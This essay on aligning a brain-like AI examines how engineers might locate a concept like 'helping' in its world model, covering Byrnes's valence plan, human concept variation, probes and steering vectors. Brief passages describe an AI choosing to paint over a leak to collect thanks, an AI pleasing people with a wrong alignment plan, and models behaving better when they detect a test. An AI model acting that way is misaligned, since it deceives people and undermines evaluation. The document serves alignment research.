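# Choosing among several nearby concepts an AI's world model holds for one human word

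## The plan to reward an AI for a concept it has already learned

AI alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. Much of it concerns existing systems, such as chatbots, but some researchers are preparing instead for brain-like AI, which nobody has built. Such an AI would use learning algorithms similar to those a human brain uses over a lifetime. Steven Byrnes classes it as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he expects the problem of aligning it to have somewhat more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with the language models of the 2020s.

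In 2023 Byrnes proposed a plan for aligning such a system. An AI that has absorbed a great deal of human language will have learned the concept "human flourishing", so engineers could find the internal activity that goes with that concept and make the concept attractive to the AI. Byrnes called the plan mediocre but the least bad one he knew. He also thought it so obvious that any developer of brain-like AI would think of it immediately, so its first step, finding the concept, deserves close examination.

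### Thoughts and their valence

Two parts of a brain-like AI matter for the plan. One is the *world model*, which learns to predict the AI's surroundings. If it predicts that a ball will bounce and the ball doesn't, the model changes so that it expects no bounce from that ball next time. After enough corrections, the model holds reusable pieces of knowledge, called *concepts*, about things such as balls, shops, people and promises. A concept applies to many instances and need not have a word. Byrnes calls the combination of concepts active at any moment a *thought*, which may be a perception, a memory, a plan or a daydream.

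The other part assigns each thought a *valence*, a number for how good or bad the thought seems to the system. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, gives the example of thinking about opening the window. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, grows stronger and may lead to movement. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Valence belongs to the thought, not the activity. A person with mixed feelings about the gym can think of going as keeping a New Year's resolution, which appeals, or as a trip to somewhere loud, cold and smelly, which doesn't.

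In reinforcement learning terms, valence is roughly the system's learned value, an estimate from past rewards of how promising the present course is. Byrnes adds that in the brain it also includes some of the reward itself, as when pain immediately makes a thought bad. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a learning subsystem in the brain and a steering subsystem that trains it. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds the model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. Byrnes locates the steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes fix most of the wiring and where drives such as hunger originate. In an AI, a reward function would stand in for those drives, and programmers could write it however they liked.

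But fixed wiring can't be designed around the contents of a world model that hasn't been learned yet, so something has to connect the two. Byrnes proposes the *thought assessor*, a learned function that scores the current thought on one quality. His example is a thought about kittens shivering in cold rain. The brain produces the activity behind that thought because it helps with recognising and reasoning about kittens. An assessor that predicts crying receives a copy of the same activity and learns from experience that tears tend to follow, without anyone labelling the pattern as sad. Byrnes guesses that a human brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors, for things like sweet tastes and goosebumps, and one of them supplies a learned guess at valence. For an AI, engineers would choose the qualities, and the first on Byrnes's list of safety-related ones is whether a thought involves the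 AI being helpful.

### From the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes introduces the plan with a thought experiment. Suppose the most impressive person you can think of says the moon is wonderful, and this makes you a moon enthusiast. You would gaze at the moon more often. You might collect moon-themed trading cards, or volunteer if NASA wanted astronauts for a lunar trip, and you would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow the moon up. Nobody taught you each of these behaviors separately. Byrnes attributes them all to a single change, which is that thoughts containing the concept "the moon" now have high valence.

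Byrnes points out that people attach valence to bare concepts, such as the moon. He grants that it is odd to call the moon good, since it is neither a plan one can carry out nor a state of the world one can try to bring about. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), he treats a concept's valence as a rule of thumb learned from experience, so a plan or an imagined future seems better the more it involves the concept.

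The plan changes what an AI values, much as the impressive person changed what the moon enthusiast valued. Engineers first let the system learn about the world, perhaps by passive watching. They intervene once it has the concept "human flourishing" but before it can resist or evade them. They find the activity that corresponds to the concept, set its valence very high, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero. The AI then judges each possible plan by how strongly the plan activates that concept.

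Setting the valence of everything else to zero would leave the AI with no direct reason to recharge its batteries. It could in principle reason that recharging eventually serves human flourishing, but Byrnes doubts that a system with limited knowledge could manage with such reasoning alone. He suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while useful habits gain new valence from the goal they serve.

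Byrnes also describes a version that trains a thought assessor instead of editing values by hand. People go through videos second by second and mark good examples of human flourishing, along with moments when someone says the words "human flourishing". The assessor learns to predict the marks, and the AI later receives reward in proportion to the assessor's score. A learning algorithm searches for the concept in this version, but whether it finds the right one still depends on what the marked moments have in common.

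Not every goal suits this plan. Byrnes preferred "human flourishing" to elaborate philosophical ideals because he could tell roughly which real situations would match it. He passed over "I am being helpful" partly because a film shows somebody else helping, whereas the engineers want the AI itself to help. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) still thinks that a goal for single-minded pursuit has to be simple enough to install: more or less a single concept, something concrete, something that can be checked immediately, or something about people's feelings.

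At the end of 2025, Byrnes named two general approaches to aligning a brain-like AI, this plan and a reward function modelled on human social instincts, and judged that both had severe, perhaps insoluble, problems. His main concerns about this plan were that the AI keeps learning after the edit and that its motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. By July 2026 he was "much more pessimistic" about the plan than about the social-instinct approach.

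### Valence as a weighted sum

Why should an edit to one concept change the appeal of so many plans? Byrnes's answer is a simple model in which a thought consists of pieces and its valence is roughly a weighted average of theirs:

V(thought) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the valence of one piece of the thought, and each w is the share of the thought that the piece makes up. The shares add up to 1 and depend on what the thinker is attending to. In a made-up example, the thought is of a moon poster on the wall, and its pieces are "the moon" with a share of 0.5, "poster on the wall" with 0.3 and "white circle on a black background" with 0.2. Before the conversion their valences are 1, 1 and 0, so the thought scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. If the valence of "the moon" alone rises to 8, the thought scores 4 + 0.3 + 0 = 4.3. Thoughts of trading cards and lunar voyages also gain in proportion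 to the share that "the moon" makes up in each.

One awkward case for the model is the thought "a villain will blow up the moon," which the formula should make attractive because it contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two steps, in which the moon is present and then gone, and that the loss makes the thought's value negative, though he leaves the details open. The thought of avoiding traffic is a similar case because it includes something bad but feels good. Byrnes supposes that the thinker is mostly picturing clear roads.

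In June 2026 Byrnes revised this part of *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* to claim only that the learned guess at valence is roughly linear. The formula fails when innate drives override that guess. This may matter less for the plan than it does for people. If the engineers give the AI no such drives, the edited sum alone determines valence.

A reader had already made a more basic objection, that Byrnes seemed to invent new pieces whenever the old ones failed to add up and gave no reason to expect that a suitable set always exists. Byrnes conceded that he had not justified the claim. He had withheld the details because he did not want to speed up the building of such systems, and he thought a weaker version, linear only in some circumstances, would serve most of his purposes. The weighted sum is therefore a working assumption with no experimental support, and the plan depends heavily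 on it. The reader's objection applies directly to any attempt to find "helping", because the sum is over whatever pieces the AI has, and these may not be the pieces people have words for.

### A world model without labels

An engineer who wants to raise the v for "helping" has to know where that concept is in the world model. Programmers wrote only the learning algorithm, which filled the model with whatever improved its predictions. The model may contain a pattern that deserves the name "helping", but nothing in it is labeled with that name.

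Reading the AI's whole world model is hardly practical. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, allows that people might eventually understand any one entry, though he doubts even this, because a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that nobody can put into words. The model would have millions of entries, and the AI would keep learning, so an old reading could go out of date. A developer who kept pausing the system to read it again might lose to a less careful competitor.

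Engineers can avoid most of this work by *evoking* the concept, which means presenting material that should bring it to mind and recording which internal activity appears. An AI that understands human speech has to respond in some way to the word "helping", and that response gives engineers a place to start. In Byrnes's example, the AI watches a film in which a character says "human flourishing" and engineers note what becomes active, although the activity might represent the spoken words rather than their meaning.

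Suppose the engineers are looking at the values inside a toy world model with only three units. When the model processes a clip of a woman carrying her neighbour's shopping upstairs, the units take the values (3, 4, 1). This list is called an *activation*. A second clip, of a man carrying his own shopping, gives (4, −3, 1). The engineers can't use the first unit to pick out helping, because it is more active in the clip where nobody is helping.

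A combination of units does better. Take the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0), multiply each unit's value by the matching number, and add. The first clip gives 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, and the second gives 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. A fixed pattern used in this way is a *direction*, and the sum measures how much of something is present. If the sum is high in scene after scene of people helping, and low elsewhere, the direction is a *feature*: it responds to an identifiable property of the input. (A single unit can be a feature too, if researchers find one by breaking activations down into parts.)

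A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns these numbers from examples. Given many activations, each labeled for whether someone was helping, it might learn 0.6, 0.8 and 0, with the rule that a weighted sum above 2.5 means helping. If the probe succeeds, the property can be read from the activation, but the AI may not use that pattern in its own reasoning. All these terms come from work on existing networks, mostly language and vision models, and a brain-like world model might store its concepts differently.

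### Four candidates for "helping"

The toy example had one direction to find, but Byrnes expects something messier. He considered matching an AI's world model to one that people can read, such as Cyc, a database of hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts. He concluded that the best one could hope for was a "fuzzy, many-to-many match" with holes on both sides. One word may correspond to several internal representations, and one representation may correspond to several words. The holes are words with no counterpart in the AI and representations for which people have no word.

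Byrnes expected this but had no brain-like AI to test it on. He took a little hope from machine translation that works without paired texts. If software can align two languages using only their internal structure, parts of two world models that have matching structures may well describe the same thing.

Suppose, then, that engineers evoke "helping" and find several representations that respond. Each is a *candidate*, a representation that might be the one they meant. Four will serve as a running example:

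- BENEFIT is active when someone is better off because of another's act.
- COMPLIANCE is active when someone does what another person asked.
- THANKS is active when someone receives thanks or approval.
- MENTION is active when someone is talking about help.

In everyday life the four often occur together, and it takes slightly unusual scenes to separate them.

| Scene | BENEFIT | COMPLIANCE | THANKS | MENTION |
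| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man holds a ladder when his neighbour asks, and hears "thanks for your help" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A nurse turns an unconscious patient to prevent bedsores | yes | no | no | no |
| A clerk retypes a list that nobody will read, because the manager asked | no | yes | no | no |
| A salesman gets warm thanks for a gadget that does not work | no | no | yes | no |
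| A teacher explains the verb "to help" | no | no | no | yes |

Engineers who used only scenes like the ladder would see all four respond and would have no grounds for choosing among them. The AI's later behaviour could depend a great deal on the choice. Say it is weighing two ways to deal with a damp ceiling. It can mend the roof unobserved, a thought in which BENEFIT has a share of 0.6 and THANKS 0.1. Or it can paint over the stain and collect the owner's gratitude, where BENEFIT has 0 and THANKS 0.6. With a valence of 10 on BENEFIT and 0 on everything else, mending scores 6 and painting 0. Put the 10 on THANKS instead, and mending scores 1 while painting scores 6. (These numbers are inventions for illustration, as are any attached to the four candidates later.)

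Byrnes describes a less everyday case of the same error. If an AI's overriding goal is for people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, and they ask it for a plan to align a superintelligence, at best it will try to please and convince them. The plan could still be wrong. Experts in the field already disagree about which alignment plans would work, so some of them must have found a wrong one convincing.

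## What people mean by one word

The four candidates for "helping" were all concepts in the AI's world model, but some of the difficulty may come from the word itself. If people don't share one concept of helping, engineers could read that model perfectly and still not know which part of it to reward.

Sometimes a word has several senses. "Tie" can mean something worn round the neck or a drawn match. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) examines software that represents each word as a list of numbers. The list for "tie" is a mixture of separate patterns, and the main ones lie close to words about clothing and words about competition records. "Help" has stray senses too, as in "I can't help laughing", where it doesn't mean "assist". These senses should cause little trouble, because engineers can leave such sentences out of the material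 they use to evoke the concept.

It is harder when the instances of a word resemble one another without sharing a definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess, football and patience have no single feature that makes them all games, but each is like some of the others, as members of a family may share a nose or a way of walking. Wittgenstein called this *family resemblance*. Helping can work the same way. Consider three scenes:

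- A neighbour, when asked, spends an hour on a car that still won't start.
- A passer-by carries a pram up some steps without waiting for a request.
- A colleague, when asked, says where the stapler is.

Most people would probably use the word "helping" for an act that was requested and took some effort, for one that took some effort and had a good result, and for one that was requested and had a good result. No feature is present in all three.

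An AI could still have a single direction for helping. If each of the three features has a weight of 1 and any total above 1.5 counts as helping, each scene counts with a score of 2, while an uninvited attempt that achieves nothing scores only 1. But the clerk who retypes a list that nobody will read also scores 2, for being asked and taking some trouble, and people might well disagree about whether the clerk is helping. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a classic finding of similar disagreement by the linguist William Labov. People drew the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and they disagreed more about odd vessels than about typical ones.

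### Counting the meanings of a common noun

Marti and colleagues tried to estimate how many versions of a word's meaning exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one target word. For "finch", one question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants saw every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

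People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. The researchers grouped participants who answered alike, using a statistical method that adds a group only when the gain in predicting answers outweighs the extra complexity. The method also accounts for people's inconsistency, so that random variation in their answers isn't counted as a new meaning. With up to 100 people per word, it produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

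Marti and colleagues used a formula from ecology to estimate how many versions they had missed. If ecologists find many species only once in a survey, they have probably missed others. In its basic form, the formula adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a word has ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula adds 16/4 = 4, for a total of 14. The researchers concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions. The chance that two people share a version was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

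Participants were largely unaware of this. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them almost regardless of how many did, even when hardly anyone else gave the same answer. Their guesses rose reliably only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied instead of making comparisons. They agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals. However, some participants may have differed over the meaning of "graceful" rather than over seals.

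"Ten to thirty meanings" is a strong description of these results, because the experiments measured what people associate with a word and how they compare it with others. They didn't measure where people stop applying the word, which matters more if an AI is going to pursue whatever falls under it. Two people could sort every bird in a garden into finches and non-finches identically and still disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. But Marti and colleagues used few items and didn't concentrate on borderline cases, and they think a study that did might find more variation. Their result about overconfidence seems more useful for the plan. An engineer who marks film clips as "helping" or "not helping" will probably overestimate how many people would mark them the same way.

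### Neighbours in different countries

Translation gives another way to check whether people share a concept. Dictionaries match the English word "neighbours" with words in Chinese and Hebrew, but speakers of the three languages may not think of neighbours in the same way. In *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*, Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025) recruited 17,686 speakers of ten languages in 19 regions. Participants rated 159 relationships, such as siblings, co-workers and neighbours, on features including intimacy, equality and how much money changes hands.

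The structure was much the same everywhere. Five broad dimensions, including formality and equality, accounted for most of the ratings, and the pattern in any one region could be predicted from the other regions, with correlations above 0.68. The same dimensions appeared among 229 Mosuo people, who live in a small farming society in the Himalayas.

Within this shared structure, the positions of some words varied between cultures. People around the world held similar views of family and romance but differed more about public relationships. For Chinese participants, the fifteen relationships most similar to "neighbours" were all informal, while for Israelis and Americans several public and impersonal relationships were also close to it. Across the 19 regions, people tended to see neighbours as more formal where education, wealth and urbanisation were higher. Americans rated the relationship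 between ancestor and descendant as distant, but Chinese participants rated it as less distant, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the veneration of ancestors.

Poor translation probably doesn't explain these differences, because the researchers got similar results with a fresh list of 258 relationships gathered from Chinese text. An engineer who evokes "neighbour" in English and then in Chinese might therefore find different activity even in an AI that understands both languages perfectly. To predict what people in each place will say, the AI would have to track the difference, perhaps with one concept that shifts with context, or with two concepts.

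### Is helping three things?

Psychologists use the term *prosocial behaviour* for acts meant to benefit someone else. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, separates three kinds by the problem they address. Practical helping is for someone who can't complete a task, such as reaching a dropped object. Sharing is for someone who lacks something they want, and comforting is for someone in distress. Telling these apart matters in practice because someone upset from hunger needs food, while someone too upset to eat needs company first.

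The three behaviours appear at different ages. Practical helping begins shortly after a child's first birthday. Sharing becomes more frequent and spontaneous between 18 and 24 months, and comforting comes last. These ages depend partly on how the behaviours are defined. *Motivating Moral Behavior* reserves "true sharing" for giving something up entirely, and reports that it becomes consistent closer to the third birthday. Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010), in *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, gave 65 children, aged 18 or 30 months, chances to help an adult. Both age groups readily gave practical help, but the younger children found it harder to respond to the adult's emotions.

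If the three behaviours came from one general tendency to help, a child who did one often should do the others often too. In *Examining the Diversity of Prosocial Behavior*, Dunfield, Kuhlmeier and colleagues (2011) tested children aged 18 and 24 months with an unfamiliar adult who either did or didn't need something. The children helped and shared more when the adult needed something, but a child's score on one task didn't predict the score on another. In *Classifying prosocial behavior*, Dunfield and Kuhlmeier tested 95 children aged two to four. Each child was consistent over repeated trials of one kind of behaviour, but they again found no correlation between kinds.

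Later evidence weakens the case for treating helping, comforting and sharing as fully separate. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023) followed 151 Israeli children, using tasks such as fetching a dropped pen, responding to a mother who seemed hurt, and sharing a snack with a sad adult. Helping and comforting were modestly correlated (0.34 at 18 months and 0.27 at 36 months), and a statistical model that combined them but kept sharing separate fitted the data well. Sharing was also somewhat related to the other two. Paz and colleagues suggest that small differences in method may explain why some earlier studies found no links.

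None of this establishes that children have three concepts, because the tasks measured what children did. A child who understands that someone is sad may not know how to cheer them up. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, tested the concept and the skill separately. In the concept they propose, helping means making another agent's goal easier to reach or more rewarding.

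In one study, three-year-olds saw an agent collecting objects, with obstacles in the way. When the children were the helpers, they didn't reliably clear the obstacle whose removal would save the agent the most effort. But when they watched two other characters, one of whom shortened the agent's route, they could say which one had helped. So a child can recognise helping without being good at it, and skills that develop separately could still involve a single concept. In related experiments, twelve-month-olds showed no sign of having the concept of helping, although they did expect an agent to take a direct route to its own goal.

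Ordinary speech also crosses the boundaries. In *Young Children's Conceptualisations of Kindness*, a child discussing a drawing suggests the title "help people when they get hurt", using "help" for something close to comforting. Real problems also mix the types. Tunçgenç (2016), commenting on *A construct divided*, criticised the framework partly for this reason. In their *Response*, Beier and Dunfield (2018) accept that several needs often occur together, as when someone loses a wallet, fails to find it and becomes upset.

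The best reading is probably that these are three somewhat overlapping skills, which one broad concept could cover. This still complicates the plan, because BENEFIT, the most promising of the four candidates, might turn out to be three separate candidates. Each skill requires noticing a different thing (an unfinished task, an unmet want or an emotion), and an AI that learns to predict people has to notice all of them.

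The same research gives some support to the distinction between BENEFIT and COMPLIANCE. Dunfield describes an experiment in which an adult asks three-year-olds for a cup they know is broken, and they tend to hand over a working one instead. In the study by Paz and colleagues, 19 toddlers shared their snack at 18 months only after a direct request, and none of them shared spontaneously at 36 months. Of the five who had shared spontaneously at 18 months, three did so again at 36 months. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that even in small children, giving because somebody asked may have a different source from giving because somebody wants something.

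### Cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston

Some recordings once seemed to suggest that the human brain stores each concept in its own cell, which would at least give the human side of the match clear units. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some of these patients volunteer for experiments. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch describe a neuron in one patient's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. It fired strongly for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for dozens of other celebrities, places and animals.

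Other neurons responded to words as well as pictures. One fired for photographs of Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her name spoken by a synthetic voice. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), Quian Quiroga took this as evidence that the neurons responded to the person rather than to features of the picture such as brightness or color. The researchers call them *concept cells*.

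The day after researchers found the Aniston neuron, they tried more pictures related to Aniston, and the neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* adds that the Aniston neuron did not respond to a picture of Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt.

The neuron's concept may have been a broader one, such as "the blond women from *Friends*", though that doesn't fit that well with its failure to respond to Aniston with Pitt. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take the neuron to represent more than one concept. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch think that arguing over the label is largely a matter of semantics, and suggest that shared neurons may be how the brain links related concepts. The recordings can't settle what the neuron represents, because nobody can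 show a patient every possible picture.

They do give good reasons to reject one cell per concept. With billions of neurons in the brain, researchers would have almost no chance of finding the only one for Aniston. Losing that cell would also erase everything the patient knew about her, which seems very unlikely. Scientific American reports an estimate that a concept activates at most about a million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and perhaps 10 or 100 times fewer. The same article says a person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts. At these upper limits, there would be 10 billion pairings of a neuron with a concept, so each neuron would respond to ten concepts on average. With 100 times fewer neurons per concept, most neurons would respond to none.

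Not all selective neurons respond to names. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name, so a search that used names alone would have missed the other 228.

These examples are mostly famous people, characters and landmarks, which have much clearer boundaries than helping does. Sadness may be a closer comparison. In *Conceptual similarity in the brain*, Barrett argues that different instances of a concept such as "sad" need not involve the same neurons, although similar instances tend to overlap more. If that is right, even with a complete recording of a person's brain, engineers would not have a single unit for "helping" to look for in an AI.

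### Choosing the target before the search

Engineers may therefore have to decide what they mean by "helping" before they look for it. Having people vote on examples won't always settle the meaning. Suppose three people label three clips, one of someone fetching a dropped pen, one of someone giving away half a snack, and one of someone hugging a crying friend. The first person counts the pen and the snack as helping, the second counts the pen and the hug, and the third counts the snack and the hug. Each clip gets two votes out of three, so a thought assessor trained on the majority labels would learn that all three are helping, which none of the three people believes.

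A specification could instead be a list of awkward scenes with agreed answers, along with a decision about whose judgement counts when people disagree. It doesn't need a definition, since people use the word "game" without one. The broken cup would be a useful scene. Engineers who want the AI to hand over the working cup should prefer BENEFIT to COMPLIANCE, but they have to agree on that choice among themselves, because evoking the word "helping" may well activate both concepts.

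## What is found when a word is evoked

Even if the engineers agree that "helping" should mean BENEFIT, they still have to find BENEFIT in the AI's world model by evoking it. Researchers who study language and image models face the same problem and have a standard way of turning recorded activity into a candidate for the concept.

### Subtracting one average from another

The engineers collect some scenes that contain the concept and some that don't. They run the AI on every scene and record its activations. Then they average the activations in each set and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which they treat as the concept's direction. Or they can train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction.

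Researchers also have to decide where to record activations. A network processes its input in successive stages, or *layers*, and a language model has a separate activation for each piece of the text at each layer. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) notes that the best layer and position in the text depend on the problem, and that finding them may require a search.

In the toy world model with three units, subtraction can give the wrong direction. The clip of a woman carrying her neighbour's shopping gave the activation (3, 4, 1), and the clip of a man carrying his own gave (4, −3, 1), so the difference is (−1, 7, 0). The 1s cancel, which is fine if the third unit responds to shopping, since both clips contain some. But (−1, 7, 0) points in a different direction from (0.6, 0.8, 0), which worked for helping.

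Suppose another direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), measures whether a man is in the shot. The first clip then has 5 of helping and 0 of man, and the second has 0 of helping and 5 of man. So the difference is

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (−1, 7, 0)

The engineers wanted "helping" but got equal parts "helping" and "no man present". Adding clips of both men and women helping and not helping would cancel out the second part.

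### What comes along with the word

The same thing happens with any number of features. Suppose an activation h is a sum of features, where each d is a direction of length 1 and each a is the strength of that feature at the moment:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

This is an approximation even for existing networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, and nobody knows whether a brain-like world model would fit the formula. If it does, the rest is arithmetic. Averaging and subtracting work on each term separately, so

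average with the concept − average without it = Σ Δaᵢdᵢ

Here Δa is a feature's average strength in the first set minus its average strength in the second. A feature drops out only if the two averages are equal. The sum therefore includes everything else that tends to accompany the concept, and nothing in it shows which term the engineers intended.

Suppose that each of the four candidates is either on, with strength 1, or off, and that their directions are perpendicular. Δa is then the difference between two percentages. The engineers found their helping scenes by searching film scripts for the word "help", so nearly all of these scenes include talk of help. The *cosine* of two directions measures how well they line up. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

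| Candidate | On in helping scenes | On in other scenes | Δa | Cosine with the result | Cosine after balancing mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BENEFIT | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| COMPLIANCE | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| THANKS | 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| MENTION | 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |

Each candidate's cosine is its Δa divided by the length of the whole vector, √(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.26. The direction the engineers found mostly represents talk of help. If they gave it a high valence, the teacher explaining the verb "to help" would score 0.72 and the nurse turning an unconscious patient would score only 0.48.

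The last column shows what happens if spoken mentions are equally common in both sets and nothing else changes. The engineers might do this by adding scenes in which people discuss help that nobody gives. MENTION drops out, the length falls to about 0.88, and the nurse scores 0.68 while the teacher scores 0. But a clerk who follows a pointless order and gets thanked for it scores 0.57 + 0.46 = 1.03, which is still higher than the nurse's score. The engineers could also balance the scenes for orders and thanks, but they can only balance the things they have thought of.

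A probe is more flexible than a subtraction because training can lower the weight on a feature that varies a lot for unrelated reasons. But the probe will also use any feature that helps separate the two sets, and in these scenes the most useful one is MENTION.

### "Person saying the words"

Byrnes's example of a film in which a character says "human flourishing" has the same problem. The activity this evokes might represent a person saying those words, or even a person saying them in a YouTube video. Byrnes accepted that this could make the plan fail. He suggested treating the activity only as a candidate, then studying when it appears and what it connects to. He also thought it especially important for the AI to understand that the real world is real and videos aren't, which might require some training in a robot body.

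Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Ana helped Ben" uses the word "helped", while "'helped' has six letters" only mentions it. MENTION is broader than the philosophers' term, since it covers any talk about help, including offers, refusals and complaints. Such talk can be a sign that help is missing, as it usually is when someone shouts "Help!"

The version of the plan with marked videos has this confusion built in, because some of the marks are for moments when someone says the words. An assessor that learns to predict the marks therefore has to respond partly to speech. Byrnes expected the assessor to connect most strongly to the intended concept and somewhat to related ones, such as happiness, love and wisdom, which would also be a mixture, though a fairly benign one.

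Some evidence suggests that language models keep a concept apart from the words in front of them, so the engineers would have something to find. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a sentence while researchers added the vector for an unrelated word to the models' activations. When the vector was added at intermediate strengths and in certain layers, the models could sometimes both copy the sentence and name the added concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two model families, the circuits that represent a concept don't overlap with the circuits that generate the output. Neither result means that subtracting averages will find the concept and leave out the word. Engineers can keep the word out of the scenes by using stories that show a concept without naming it, as researchers have done with emotions.

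### What probes and averages pick up in practice

Experiments on existing networks have found many of these mixtures. Researchers often look for the concept "being evaluated", because a model that detects a test might behave better during it. They usually compare activations on test questions with activations on ordinary user requests. But test questions are often multiple choice and ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe can succeed by detecting the format.

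Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe for evaluation detects evaluation itself or only the format of a test. A probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained in the usual way, classified 98.8% of standard test questions as evaluation and no ordinary requests. When another model rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation too. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting whether a prompt looked like a benchmark.

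Devbunova next trained a probe on examples in which both formats appeared in both classes, the same remedy as balancing the scenes for mentions. This second probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and detected all the conversational test items, which the first probe had missed entirely. This is good evidence that balancing removes a known confusion, but weaker evidence that the second probe found "being evaluated". All the ordinary requests came from a single collection of user chats, and the conversational test items came from a different set of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collection.

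*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness, in that they depend more on trigger words and phrasing than on meaning.

High accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes to detect objects such as horses from the activations of an image model. They then collected the horse probe's false positives and trained a second probe to detect pictures like those. None of the second probe's positive examples contained a horse, so it presumably relied on things that go with horses, such as fields and fences. Over 148 concepts, these deliberately wrong probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The cosine between the wrong and ordinary probes' directions for the same concept averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44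 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

Subtracting averages has the same weakness. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes so that the concept appears in the text. They used ten concepts and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mixture of topics, and another set of the same size took about 90% of its examples from one topic. With the lopsided set, the direction from the overall average to the concept's average had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2.

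Deleting the topic's direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing the topic first. Finding a confounder's direction also runs into the original problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this direction can come out mixed with the real concept if the two occur together. Engineers who subtracted MENTION might also subtract some of BENEFIT.

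The method Xenos and colleagues propose needs no topic labels. It discards directions along which the examples of other concepts vary, and it scored 0.543 with the lopsided examples. It works well for a topic that many concepts share, but it would probably leave MENTION in place, since scenes collected for other concepts would rarely include talk of help.

Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Noël paired them in all 36 combinations around the same task text and calculated a direction for each pair in ten language models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Only 27.3% of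 the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

A single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly, so hundreds more would have added little. Similarly, if engineers took all their helping scenes from one television series and split them in half, both halves might give the same direction because of how that series presents helping. The engineers could mistake this agreement for confirmation.

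*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way. Disagreement among these differences is therefore a useful warning that steering may be unreliable. Agreement is less informative, because if every helping scene includes talk of help, the differences can all point toward MENTION.

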